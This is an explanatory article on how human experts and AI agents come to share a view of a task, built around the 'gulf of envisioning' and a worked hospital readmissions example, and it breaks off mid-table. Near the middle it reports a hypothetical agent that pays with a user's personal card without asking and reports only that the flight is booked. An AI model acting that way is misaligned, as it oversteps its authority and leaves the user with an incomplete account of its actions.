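# The gulf of envisioning: how a human expert and an AI agent come to share a view of a task

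## What it means for a person and an AI agent to see a task differently

Human-computer interaction is the field that studies how people use computing systems and how designers can make those systems easier to use. Since the mid-1980s its researchers have described much of the trouble people have with machines as a "gulf" between what a person wants and what the machine takes in or gives back. The gulf of envisioning is a recent addition. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, coined the term for the distance between what a person first intends and a request that foresees how a language model will interpret it and carry it out. (A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce text of its own. People usually direct it by typing a request, or prompt.)

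The problem grows when the model does a whole job instead of answering a question. The person's picture of the job and the one the model works from can differ for a long time before anyone finds out. Much of the vocabulary for describing this is older than language models.

### Two gulfs from the 1980s

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, used a refrigerator he owned to explain why simple machines can be hard to operate. It had a freezer compartment and a fresh-food compartment, and a control labeled for each. But the controls interacted, so neither one independently set the temperature of the compartment on its label. Norman suspected that the machine had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. According to the instruction plate, the owner had to set both controls and then allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle.

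Norman divided the use of any such device into seven stages. For an owner whose milk keeps going sour, they run roughly like this:

1. Establishing the goal: the milk should stay fresh.
2. Forming the intention: make the fresh-food compartment colder.
3. Specifying the action sequence: work out which control to turn, which way and how far.
4. Executing the action: turn it.
5. Perceiving the state of the system: a day later, read a thermometer on the shelf.
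6. Interpreting that state: decide whether the compartment really is colder, and whether the new setting is the reason.
7. Evaluating the result against the goal and the intention.

In this scheme, a goal is a state the person wants to reach, and an intention is the decision to act in order to reach it. Norman offered the stages as an approximation, since people skip some, repeat others and take them out of order.

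The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user intends and the actions a system offers. The owner crosses it in stages two to four, and the misleading labels widen it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what a system has done and what the user can make out and judge. The owner crosses it in stages five to seven, and the delay widens it because after a day the owner may no longer remember what they changed or why.

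A gulf of evaluation can be wide even when a display provides all the information a person needs, because the information may not be in the form the person's question requires. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, described an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises but has a meter that shows only the current level. The operator has to watch the meter for a while and subtract one reading from another mentally to work out the rate.

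### What a language model takes over

Another of Norman's examples shows where a language model becomes involved in a task. A writer prints a draft of a letter, thinks it looks wrong, and intends to improve its appearance. That intention gives little hint of what to do, so the writer forms a second, to change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, and then a third, to replace one formatting code with another throughout the file. The writer can start typing commands only after forming the third intention.

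Today the writer can type just the first intention into a text box, and the model chooses the codes and applies them. Subramonyam and colleagues say this narrows the gulf of execution, because the user no longer has to specify and execute actions, "leaving only intention to the user". But block paragraphs were one choice among many, and a wider margin or another typeface might also have improved the letter. In 1986 the writer had to make that choice because the editor accepted only specific commands. A system that accepts any request lets the writer leave the choice open without noticing it.

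Menus and buttons also helped users form an intention. Norman observed that visible options remind users of what is possible, and an empty text box shows no such options. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, most research on interaction took the forming of intentions as given, since the designer of a "Bold" button doesn't need to know why a user wants bold type.

According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), some older systems tried to guess what users wanted by matching their actions against a structure the system already held, such as a set of known plans. An incomplete request was a temporary problem that ended when the system found a match. A general-purpose language model has no closed set of plans to match against, so incompleteness is a permanent part of using it.

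None of this makes results easier to judge. Subramonyam and colleagues think the gulf of evaluation may even widen, because a language model's output is probabilistic and the user has to check its facts, relevance and quality.

### When many steps pass before anyone looks

People use "AI agent" in many different ways, with no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A slightly narrower sense matters for the gulf of envisioning, in which an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps rather than only answering in text.

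Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that one prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In the earlier study, the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. In an ordinary session, the number of decisions is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to checking than the delay. Both sets of figures come from interactive sessions, mostly programming, so they are limited evidence about agents that run with nobody at the keyboard.

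The same data suggest that the user doesn't always hold the whole intention. Anthropic had a model read the transcripts, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and only 20% of the execution decisions. So the agent made about 30% of the planning decisions, which one would expect people to want to make themselves. The classification is coarse, and although some people surely meant to delegate these choices, others may not have known there was a choice to make.

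By the time the user sees the output, the agent has already made the decisions behind it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about spreadsheet agents in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, where each decision ends up as a formula behind a cell that shows only a number. A user who could have spotted an error at the step where it happened may not see it in the totals, and has to work backward from the result to the reasoning.

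A person who dislikes a one-paragraph answer can reword the prompt and get another within seconds. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, point out that this loop breaks down when results take hours or days, so people must foresee the ambiguities before the work starts. The 16 professionals in their study wrote rigid, exhaustive instructions for an AI, but gave a human colleague a general direction and room to explore. They never ran the instructions, so the study is evidence of what people expect from agents but did not test how agents would behave.

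A person and an agent can also come to see a task differently partway through, even if the request was complete at the start. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that some agents lost explicit constraints along the way, such as a required file format, and some carried on without evidence they needed when they should have asked the user.

### Task models, and a count of readmissions

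A person and an AI agent see a task differently when they have different task models. A task model is what a party takes the task to be: its goal, its requirements, the steps allowed and what counts as done. This differs from the better-known term "mental model", which Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, define as a person's internal representation of a system. They complain that researchers use the term loosely. Someone can have an excellent mental model of an agent, and know exactly which files it reads and which commands it runs, while the two have different task models. An agent's task model is whatever interpretation of the task its actions follow, and the term implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

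The person here is a domain expert, who knows the task's field and can judge the result but need not be a programmer. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and who catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

The following case is an invented illustration. A hospital epidemiologist, who studies patterns of illness and care across the hospital's patients, asks an agent to "count readmissions within 30 days and show the trend". The epidemiologist wants to know whether the hospital sends patients home too early. The request leaves at least three things open:

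- **Planned readmissions.** A patient who returns for scheduled chemotherapy has been admitted again, but the return is no sign of a hasty discharge.
- **Transfers.** When a patient moves to a sister hospital, the records may show a discharge and a new admission on the same day, though the patient never went home.
- **The clock.** The 30 days could start at the first admission or at the discharge that ended it.

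Official definitions settle some of this. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a US federal scheme, counts unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge, to the same hospital or another applicable one, and leaves out some planned readmissions. An agent that knew the rule would have good grounds for two of the three choices. But official counts differ. The federal program covers particular conditions and procedures, such as heart failure and pneumonia, while Maryland's hospital regulator, HSCRC, uses a rate covering all causes and all payers. The right rule also depends on the purpose. An epidemiologist forecasting demand for beds would have good reason to include planned returns, since those patients need beds too.

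Suppose that this epidemiologist excludes planned returns, treats a transfer as one continuous stay and starts the clock at discharge. The agent also treats a transfer as one stay, but it includes planned returns and starts the clock at admission. Four patients had their first stay in March:

| Patient | First stay | Next admission | Epidemiologist | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 1–15 | April 8, emergency | Counts (day 24) | Leaves out (day 38) |
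| B | March 1–4 | March 20, scheduled chemotherapy | Leaves out (planned) | Counts (day 19) |
| C | March 5–10 | March 10, transfer to sister hospital | Leaves out (same stay) | Leaves out (same stay) |
| D | March 2–6 | March 15, emergency | Counts (day 9) | Counts (day 13) |
| Total | | | 2 | 2 |

The totals agree, and the patients behind them do not.

### Agreement in words, an accepted result and the next case

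Before starting, the agent might reply that it will count readmissions within 30 days and plot them by month, and the epidemiologist might say yes. They now agree on the wording, but neither has mentioned planned returns or when the 30 days start, and each still means something different by "readmission". Research on grounding studies whether such an exchange establishes enough shared understanding to go on.

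The epidemiologist may then accept the result, because two readmissions in March is about what they expected and the chart looks sensible. Acceptance is stronger evidence than agreement in words, because the expert has seen at least some work, but its strength depends on how well they checked that work. To find the error here, someone would have to ask for the list of patients. People often skip such checks. Sabouri and colleagues cite research in which users accept AI output by default once checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Measures of success in everyday use have the same limit. Anthropic looks for signs like passing tests, committed code and a user's explicit approval, but says it cannot observe what happened to the work afterward.

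The epidemiologist wants to know whether the agent would handle the next case as they would. Say that in April the hospital expands its chemotherapy service, and scheduled returns double. The agent's count would rise, while the epidemiologist's would stay flat. The task and the agent are the same as in March, but the mix of patients no longer happens to cancel out the difference between the two rules.

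Convergence is a lasting reduction in the difference between the expert's task model and the agent's, shown by fewer errors or corrections on new cases. The cases must be new because an agent can fix one chart without changing the rule that produced it. The reduction must last because the expert has to repeat any correction that the agent loses by the next session. Fewer errors are a more reliable sign than fewer corrections, because corrections also become rarer when the expert gets tired of checking.

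The definition doesn't specify whether the person or the agent changes their view of the task. Norman held that a gulf could be bridged only by bringing the system closer to the user or the user closer to the system. Hutchins and colleagues noticed that users sometimes move closer to the system by learning to think of the task in its terms. They saw a drawback in this, because a person who has adopted the system's way of thinking may never form some intentions. If the epidemiologist got used to the agent's charts and began to count from admission too, the two task models would converge, but patient A, who came back as an emergency 24 days after going home, would be missing from both counts.

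## The gulf of envisioning and its three gaps

The epidemiologist knew the field well but still wrote a request that left three choices open. Subramonyam and colleagues offer a theory of why people do this. In their account, a good prompt depends on a mental process called envisioning, in which a person imagines the output they want, works out more specific intentions from it, and writes those down for the model. The gulf of envisioning is named after this process. "Gulf of envisionment" appears to be a variant of the term that isn't separately defined.

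According to *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026), Lam had already proposed a "gulf of goal formation" for data visualization, alongside Norman's two gulfs, because people exploring data often lack a clear plan and struggle to decide what to ask. The gulf of envisioning includes that difficulty, but the person also has to guess how a language model will interpret their words.

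### Why an open text box makes planning harder

Subramonyam and colleagues place interfaces along three dimensions. Intent specificity is how exactly users must state what they want. Functional flexibility is the range of jobs the system can do, and output determinacy is how reliably the same input produces the same output. A cash machine requires exact choices, does a handful of jobs and gives the same result every time. A language model accepts vague requests, attempts nearly any task that text can describe, and may give different answers to the same prompt.

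People like this freedom, but it makes it harder for them to picture a result before they ask for it. A writer about to type a long section heading in a word processor can picture it crowding the page and shorten it first, because the writer knows roughly how the program behaves. Nobody knows equally well how a language model turns a prompt into a result, not even experts, according to Subramonyam and colleagues. They suggest a middle position on intent specificity, such as a template for the request, rather than limiting the model to a few functions.

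### Three ways to get a toast written

Suppose someone has to give a toast at a colleague's retirement party and wants a language model's help. Subramonyam and colleagues describe three pathways to a result.

The speaker can state only the goal, such as asking the model to write a retirement toast for a colleague. This takes almost no effort, and the toast may be good enough because the model learned from many similar texts. But the speaker has skipped the planning that people do when they write, such as thinking about who will be in the room and which story to tell. They then have to judge a draft without having worked out what the toast should do, and seeing that draft may make it harder to imagine a different one.

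The speaker can instead envision the toast in detail before prompting. They decide that it should last two minutes, tell the story of the flooded archive and avoid jokes about age, and include all of this in the prompt. The result will probably be better, but planning in this much detail is hard because people normally plan a little, write a little, and let what they have written suggest the next decision. Subramonyam and colleagues compare planning this way to giving instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

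The speaker can also take a rough draft into another tool, such as a word processor, and finish it there. Editing the text directly gives them the feedback they lacked when writing the prompt. Some tools have a built-in language model, so the speaker can prompt and edit in one place.

AI agents complicate the dedicated-tool pathway because the agent, rather than the person, uses the spreadsheet or code editor. For the person, this is close to stating the goal and waiting. The agent plans, acts and adjusts in small steps, and the decisions that would have occurred to the person along the way come up while only the agent is working.

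### The capability, instruction and intentionality gaps

The theory divides the gulf of envisioning into three gaps. The 2024 paper's wording varies, but each gap makes most sense as something the person lacks.

A person has a **capability gap** when they don't know what the model can do with a task, and so can't tell which parts to spell out. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of cutting a two-page text to one page. A human writer would make many choices about what to keep, and the user has to try different prompts to find out which of those choices to specify. The epidemiologist might not know whether the agent can see the field that marks an admission as planned, or whether it can match a patient's records across the two hospitals. If it can't match them, rewording the prompt won't make it handle transfers correctly.

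A person has an **instruction gap** when they know what they want but can't find words that the model will interpret as they intend. (An earlier draft of the paper called this the language gap.) Suppose the epidemiologist adds "unplanned returns only", and the agent keeps just the patients who came in through the emergency department. It then leaves out a patient whose doctor found a problem at a clinic visit and sent them straight to a ward, even though that return was also unplanned.

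This part of the theory has probably aged the most. Subramonyam and colleagues described the models of 2023 as so sensitive to phrasing that slight changes could produce very different outputs. They also thought a model would treat a reworded prompt as an unrelated query when the user meant it as a correction. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have since trained models over whole conversations, in some cases to ask clarifying questions. That should make it easier to recover from a poor choice of words, but "unplanned" still has two reasonable meanings.

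A person has an **intentionality gap** when they haven't worked out what the result should be, and so have no standard to judge it by. The name comes from philosophy, where "intentionality" means a mental state's capacity to be about something. Subramonyam and colleagues say that a user who has stated only a goal will find it hard to answer "Can the LLM do better?" and may come to rely on the model and stop checking. The epidemiologist might never have thought about transfers, because to them a readmission has always meant someone who went home and came back. If the agent counted patient C, who moved to the sister hospital without going home, the epidemiologist might not be able to say right away whether that was wrong.

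*How Systems Treat Intent* offers a distinction that sharpens this one. It reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorts the details that a request leaves open into three kinds:

- **Underconstrained:** any reasonable choice will do. The epidemiologist doesn't care what color the trend line is.
- **Underexpressed:** the person has an answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. The epidemiologist would exclude planned returns and didn't mention them.
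- **Indeterminate:** the person has no answer yet, but would accept some choices and reject others on seeing them. For an epidemiologist who had never considered transfers, patient C would be such a case.

The intentionality gap lies in indeterminate details. Underexpressed details belong with the instruction and capability gaps, and underconstrained details do no harm. The request mentions none of these details, so an agent can't use it to tell the three kinds apart.

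### Two versions of the same names

Two of the paper's five authors later published a short account of the model, and the names no longer match. Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, attach "capability" and "intentionality" to different questions from those in the 2024 paper's conclusion:

| Gap | Subramonyam and colleagues | Subramonyam and Seifert |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which intentions the model can carry out | What to expect in the output |
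| Instruction | How to say what the model needs | How to give instructions for the task |
| Intentionality | What to expect, and how to evaluate the output | What the task should be |

"What to expect" has moved from the intentionality gap to the capability gap. The change is smaller than it looks, because the body of the 2024 paper already attributes the difficulty of evaluating an output to the user's failure to form clear intentions, which amounts to not having decided what the task should be. Knowing what a model can do also gives a person a better idea of what to expect from it.

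It is therefore most consistent to use "capability" for what the model can do and "intentionality" for what the person has yet to decide. Other researchers often describe the gaps without naming them. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), for instance, describes users who struggle to understand what a system can do, articulate their intentions and anticipate outputs. When other writers do use the term "capability gap", they may mean a different one of these problems.

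### Why a better display does not close the intentionality gap

The intentionality gap is easy to confuse with Norman's gulf of evaluation, since in both cases a person looks at a result and can't judge it. The gulf of evaluation comes from what the system shows, so a better display helps, whereas a person in an intentionality gap has no clear intention to compare the result with.

Suppose the agent gives the total and a list of the patients it counted. An epidemiologist who has decided to exclude planned returns will object as soon as they see patient B's chemotherapy on the list. They couldn't have seen the error from the total alone, so the problem was a gulf of evaluation, and the list closed it. An epidemiologist who has never thought about planned returns can understand the same entry but won't know whether patient B belongs there until they decide what the count is for.

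Subramonyam and colleagues seem to go too far when they also argue that traditional computing tasks had a binary outcome, either completed or not. Norman's letter writer wanted a better-looking letter, and there is no yes-or-no test for that. In Norman's final stage, the person compares the result with their goal and intention, so someone without a clear intention would have had trouble in 1986 too. Unlike the software of that time, a language model will produce a finished letter for someone who has chosen almost nothing.

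### What the theory rests on

The 2024 paper is theoretical and involved no participants or measurements. Subramonyam and colleagues derived the gaps from earlier research in cognitive science and human-computer interaction, then used them to analyze three interfaces: ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor, and Spellburst, a tool for making computer art by prompting. They also drew design patterns from 12 other systems.

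At the time of the analysis, ChatGPT displayed example prompts that showed newcomers some of what it could do but were too general to help anyone plan a piece of work. It kept no history of earlier outputs for comparison, so users had trouble learning how a change of wording had affected the result. Cursor let programmers attach an existing file so that the model could follow its style.

These are fair observations about products as they stood in 2023. But the authors started with the three gaps and looked for features that addressed them, so the exercise shows that the categories can describe an interface, but not how often people encounter each gap or whether a different set of gaps would fit better. Two of the authors had also helped to build Spellburst.

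Subramonyam and colleagues concede that the careful thinking they recommend may be rare in practice. They propose testing whether prompts that make the user's intention evident produce outputs that satisfy people more. Subramonyam and Seifert say their version of the model draws on records of people prompting generative AI. Their abstract doesn't give the number of people or any measured result, so for now the theory is more useful for sorting problems than for showing how common they are.

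### Other ways to divide the problem

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, divide the problem by stages of the work. Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI should do, process alignment is agreement on how it should do it, and evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand what it produced. Their running example is a request to "Write a TODO app". A coding assistant might reply that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items (specification), describe the libraries it will use (process), and run the finished code somewhere safe so the user can try it (evaluation). They call the matching gulfs the specification, process and validation gulfs.

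This division only partly matches the three gaps. The validation gulf is closer to Norman's gulf of evaluation than to the intentionality gap, because it mainly concerns output that is too long or too advanced for the user to check. The process gulf matters a good deal for agents but has no real counterpart in the 2024 theory.

Still, the line between "what" and "how" is less clear than it sounds. The epidemiologist considers measuring time from discharge part of what "readmission" means, while a programmer reading the agent's code sees it as one line of the method. A person who says "I don't mind how you do it" may therefore be letting the agent decide part of the definition.

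In specification alignment, the user also confirms that the system's interpretation matches their own. The user can then inspect and correct that interpretation, while in the original account of envisioning they mostly have to predict it. Terry and colleagues think that when mistakes do little harm, letting the AI try something and then refining it can be more efficient than reaching complete agreement first. They also suspect that nobody can fully close these gulfs for very capable systems, since there may be no way to tell a user everything that a system with countless uses can do.

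Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, extend this scheme to agents that people use repeatedly. They keep specification, process and evaluation, and add the principles of adaptation and recalibration. Adaptation concerns what an agent should carry forward from earlier work with a person. Recalibration concerns how people change their trust and expectations as they learn what the agent can do. The 2024 theory begins with a single prompt and barely covers either principle.

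Min, Hollan and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Making Abstraction Concrete*. (Hollan also co-wrote the 1985 paper on direct manipulation.) After surveying 457 papers on interactive systems, they proposed a gulf of abstraction, the distance between how a user organizes information mentally and how the system represents it. A system overshoots when it works at a higher level of abstraction than the user needs and undershoots when it works at a lower one. For an epidemiologist who wants to know which patients came back, a monthly total overshoots and a page of Python undershoots.

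Min and colleagues use this to reinterpret the gulf of envisioning. People can learn a conventional program because its levels of abstraction stay fixed, but a language model can respond at almost any level, so the user is trying to align with a level that keeps changing. That explains why a model may return a slogan when someone wanted a plan. It explains the readmissions case less well, because the epidemiologist and the agent were both working with "readmissions within 30 days" at the same level of detail but disagreed about which patients that included.

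### The agent's own assumptions

A more serious limit of the original concept is that it places the problem mainly in the user's head. By definition, a person closes the gulf by foreseeing what the model will do. *How Systems Treat Intent* objects that this account explains why users struggle to form an intent but focuses less on how a system handles that intent.

Jo and colleagues make a similar point in a position paper. They attribute bad interactions to both human causes, including the gulf of envisioning, and causes on the AI side. Training models to follow instructions tends to make them treat a user's intent as complete and stable, and a single text box encourages people to ask for everything at once. The system then acts on decisions the user has not yet made.

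The criticism is fair as a reading of the definition but a little unfair to Subramonyam and colleagues. They describe an error as a breakdown in the joint system of person and model, which the two need to repair together. They also suggest having a model repeat back its understanding of the instructions, as a coworker might.

Even someone very good at envisioning probably can't close the gulf alone when working with an agent. Long and Chilton imagine a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight, discovers that the company payment account has expired, pays with the user's personal card, and reports only that the flight is booked. It has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. To prevent this with a better request, the user would have had to foresee the expired account. An agent on a long job can keep finding facts that nobody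 had in mind when the user made the request, so the gulf can reopen after the work has started.

The expert and the agent can share a view of the task that is wrong about the world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, from a model gap, between what the developers assume about the world and the world itself. If the hospital's data leave out patients who return to an unrelated hospital, the epidemiologist and the agent can agree on every rule and still get the wrong count.

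*Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), a paper on software teams, defines its "intent gap" as whatever a team has agreed on but not put in writing. That gap is the same size whoever reads the text, whereas the size of the gulf of envisioning depends on the reader. A request with too little detail for one agent may be enough for another that knows more about the field.

The agent can therefore narrow the gulf too. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that progress requires both easier ways for people to guide models and models that understand their users better. If the agent had applied the federal readmissions rule, the epidemiologist would not have had to foresee the trouble with planned returns and the clock, though that rule doesn't suit every purpose.

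## How an agent fills in an incomplete request

The epidemiologist's request left three choices open, and any code the agent writes will settle them. The agent may choose a rule after reading the hospital's documents, or it may write a query that includes chemotherapy patients only because nothing in the query excludes them.

### From the request to a result

An agent gets from a short request to a task model, and then to a result, in roughly five steps:

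1. **Stated requirements.** It starts with what the request makes explicit: readmissions, 30 days, a trend.
2. **Defaults from training.** It adds whatever its training makes likely when nobody has specified otherwise, such as a line chart with one point per month and the most common meaning of "readmission".
3. **Clues in files and context.** It looks for evidence about this hospital. The data may have a column that marks admissions as planned, and last year's report may have a footnote that excludes them.
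4. **Inferred requirements.** It combines all this into an estimate of what the epidemiologist wants, perhaps a monthly count without the planned returns.
5. **Action.** It writes the query and draws the chart.

The order isn't strict. If the query returns a patient with a discharge and a new admission on the same day, the agent may go back to the files to find out how the hospital records transfers.

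In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's defaults meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left half of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the output still met them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and much worse on conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning a traveler about the weather when it matters. "Leave out a return if it was planned" is also a conditional requirement.

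The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between the two kinds of requirement seems more likely to last, because most people who want a summary want it at the top, while a condition usually applies to only one job. Defaults can also change without notice, as when one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable text if the prompt didn't ask for it. Some defaults are crude. Models without specific training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

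Files can correct an agent's default assumptions. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) explains why with a formula from software engineering, S, K ⊢ R. A specification S (what the machine should do) guarantees a requirement R (what should become true in the world) only when combined with domain knowledge K. A request like "prepare for a business trip" is too vague to serve as S. Park proposes using company policies, manuals and past records to complete it just before the agent acts, because the agent will otherwise guess. Park supports this with two worked scenarios, about business travel and industrial equipment, so it remains unclear how much the added knowledge helps.

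### What people spell out for an AI and leave out for a colleague

An agent has to fill in what people leave out, and people leave out different things for different readers. Petridis and colleagues asked each of their 16 professionals to pick a project that would take months, then spend 20 minutes specifying it for an AI and 20 minutes specifying it for a new colleague. The order varied between participants. The specifications averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague, though lengths varied widely.

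All 16 participants prescribed the AI's output in detail. One wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel a piece of research was, with the reasoning behind it. Eight named the sources the AI should use, and many wrote rules for when it should stop and check in. A participant planning a home renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, neighborhood records and social media posts. He would have cut the list if he were instructing a person, explaining, "I hired them because they know where to go."

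Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would set up a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants had also built common ground with colleagues through hiring and working together, and didn't think they had this with an AI. They were careful with a colleague's time but felt free to give an AI everything they had.

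All 16 participants worked at the same large technology company and were experienced with AI tools, so other people may write quite different specifications. A longer specification also isn't necessarily more complete. Templates and lists of deliverables partly concern format, which is where Yang and colleagues found that models needed the least help. The conditions that models fill in badly are often the ones a person doesn't think of in advance. For example, an epidemiologist could write 346 words about the chart's layout and never mention planned returns.

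People also cannot simply write down everything. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into a prompt, performance on those requirements fell by up to 19%, and it fell most for smaller models.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply got lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, the shop will charge customers twice.

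Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, use this case to introduce a notation for what goes wrong:

- **R** is the set of true requirements, r₁ to rₙ. Each is a condition that the finished work x either meets (1) or fails (0). The outcome is their product, U(x; R) = r₁(x) × … × rₙ(x), which equals 1 only if the work meets every requirement.
- **R̃ₖ** is the user's understanding of R in round k of the exchange, which may be partial or mistaken. The user writes the instruction from it, so it represents the stated requirements.
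- **R̂ₜ** is the agent's estimate of the requirements at step t. The agent can revise it after every action, using whatever it has observed so far.

The difference between R̃₀ and R is the specification gap. An agent executes an instruction literally when its estimate stays equal to what the user has stated (R̂ₜ = R̃ₖ) throughout a round. An agent is outcome aligned when it delivers work with U = 1 while the stated requirements are still incomplete.

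An agent may learn of a missing requirement from the user, who sees the harm, realizes what was missing and writes a new instruction, but by then somebody has already paid twice. The agent can also find the requirement itself by reading the logs before it delivers anything.

The notation doesn't fit the readmissions case perfectly. R̃ represents both what the user understands and what the instruction contains, but here the two differ, because the epidemiologist knows that planned returns don't count and didn't write it down. Liu and colleagues also assume that the project fixes R in advance, but the right way to count readmissions depends on what the count is for, and the hospital's files may not record that purpose.

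### TiGanEval, a test with requirements missing

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to measure outcome alignment. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Every task has four parts:

- **A workspace** with code, documents and records of past runs. The agent can read and edit files and run experiments, and it can discover every unstated requirement this way.
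- **A simulated user**, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, who owns the project and understands only part of what it needs. If the agent asks about anything else, the user is supposed to admit not knowing.
- **A private evaluator**, which checks the five requirements on data the agent hasn't seen. Neither the agent nor the user learns the score.
- **A set of prepared observations.** For each way of failing a requirement, there is a description of what the owner would notice, such as an order charged twice.

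When a submission fails, the evaluator takes the violated requirement with the highest priority and passes the matching observation to the simulated user, who writes the next message to the agent. The agent gets up to four submissions.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the "literal" condition, its instructions told it to do only what the owner explicitly asked. In the "partial" condition, it received the same incomplete request but had instructions to treat the owner's messages as evidence and investigate the project. In the "full" condition, the owner's request contained the complete specification, and the model had one submission. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight strongest models met all five requirements:

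| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, by fourth try | Full, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
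| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

Three of these models are from OpenAI and five are from Chinese developers. Liu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model. Four small open models never succeeded with an incomplete request, but they rarely or never succeeded with a complete one either, so their results provide little evidence about how well they infer what a request leaves out.

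The models in the table scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the request was incomplete. This measure is harsh because a model that misses one requirement out of five gets no credit. The models met 42% to 69% of individual requirements on the first try with an incomplete request and 84% to 94% with a complete one. Writing a plan before acting didn't help the three models tested this way. None completed more tasks, and two met noticeably fewer requirements.

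In one task, models used the same evidence very differently. The owner wants a nightly check that compares the settings of various online services with a declared baseline. The request leaves out the requirement that a problem lasting several nights should keep one record instead of getting a new one each night. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements on its first try. After the owner complained about duplicate records, Luna went back to the project's records and changed how its code identified a problem. That fixed the duplicates and also met another requirement that nobody had mentioned. Luna had met all five by its fourth try. Kimi-K3 found two unstated requirements in the project's records before submitting anything and met three of the five on its first try. GPT-5.6-Sol met two on its first try. It fixed the first symptom the owner reported, but then a different symptom of the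 same unmet requirement appeared, and Sol never met more than two.

A complaint describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out the requirement behind it. Across all the tasks, the eight models fixed 37% to 59% of the requirements behind a complaint by their next submission, but at most 18% of those that no complaint related to.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts, this time including the small models. In 25, the agent made up its own rule in place of one the project documented. In 21, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but never fixed the problem, and in 11 it repaired only the case the owner had reported. The main problem was that the agent never ran the decisive experiment in only five attempts. So agents often had the evidence they needed, or could easily have read it, and didn't act on it.

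Research tasks were harder than software tasks, and an incomplete request did more damage there. Liu and colleagues think this is because a broken software requirement often shows up when the agent runs something, while a mistake about a range or a control group causes no error. The readmissions task has the same problem, because a query that counts from the wrong day still runs without an error.

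The benchmark probably overstates how much trouble an ordinary request would cause, because its designers deliberately removed requirements and checked that each task separated complete requests from incomplete ones. But in 100 real coding sessions they examined, 56% of opening instructions were also incomplete. The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because everything the agent needs is somewhere in the workspace.

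### What "the count looks too high" tells an agent

In March, the agent's total happened to match the epidemiologist's, so the epidemiologist had no reason to object and the agent learned nothing. Suppose that in April, after the chemotherapy service has expanded, the epidemiologist sees the new chart and says the count looks too high.

The agent is considering two readings of the request. Before the complaint, it gives "count all returns" a probability of 0.7 and "exclude planned returns" a probability of 0.3. Someone who wanted all returns might still be surprised by the number, so the complaint has a probability of 0.2 under the first reading. Under the second it has a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each starting probability (the prior) by the probability of the evidence under that reading (the likelihood), then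 divides by the total:

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the complaint | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
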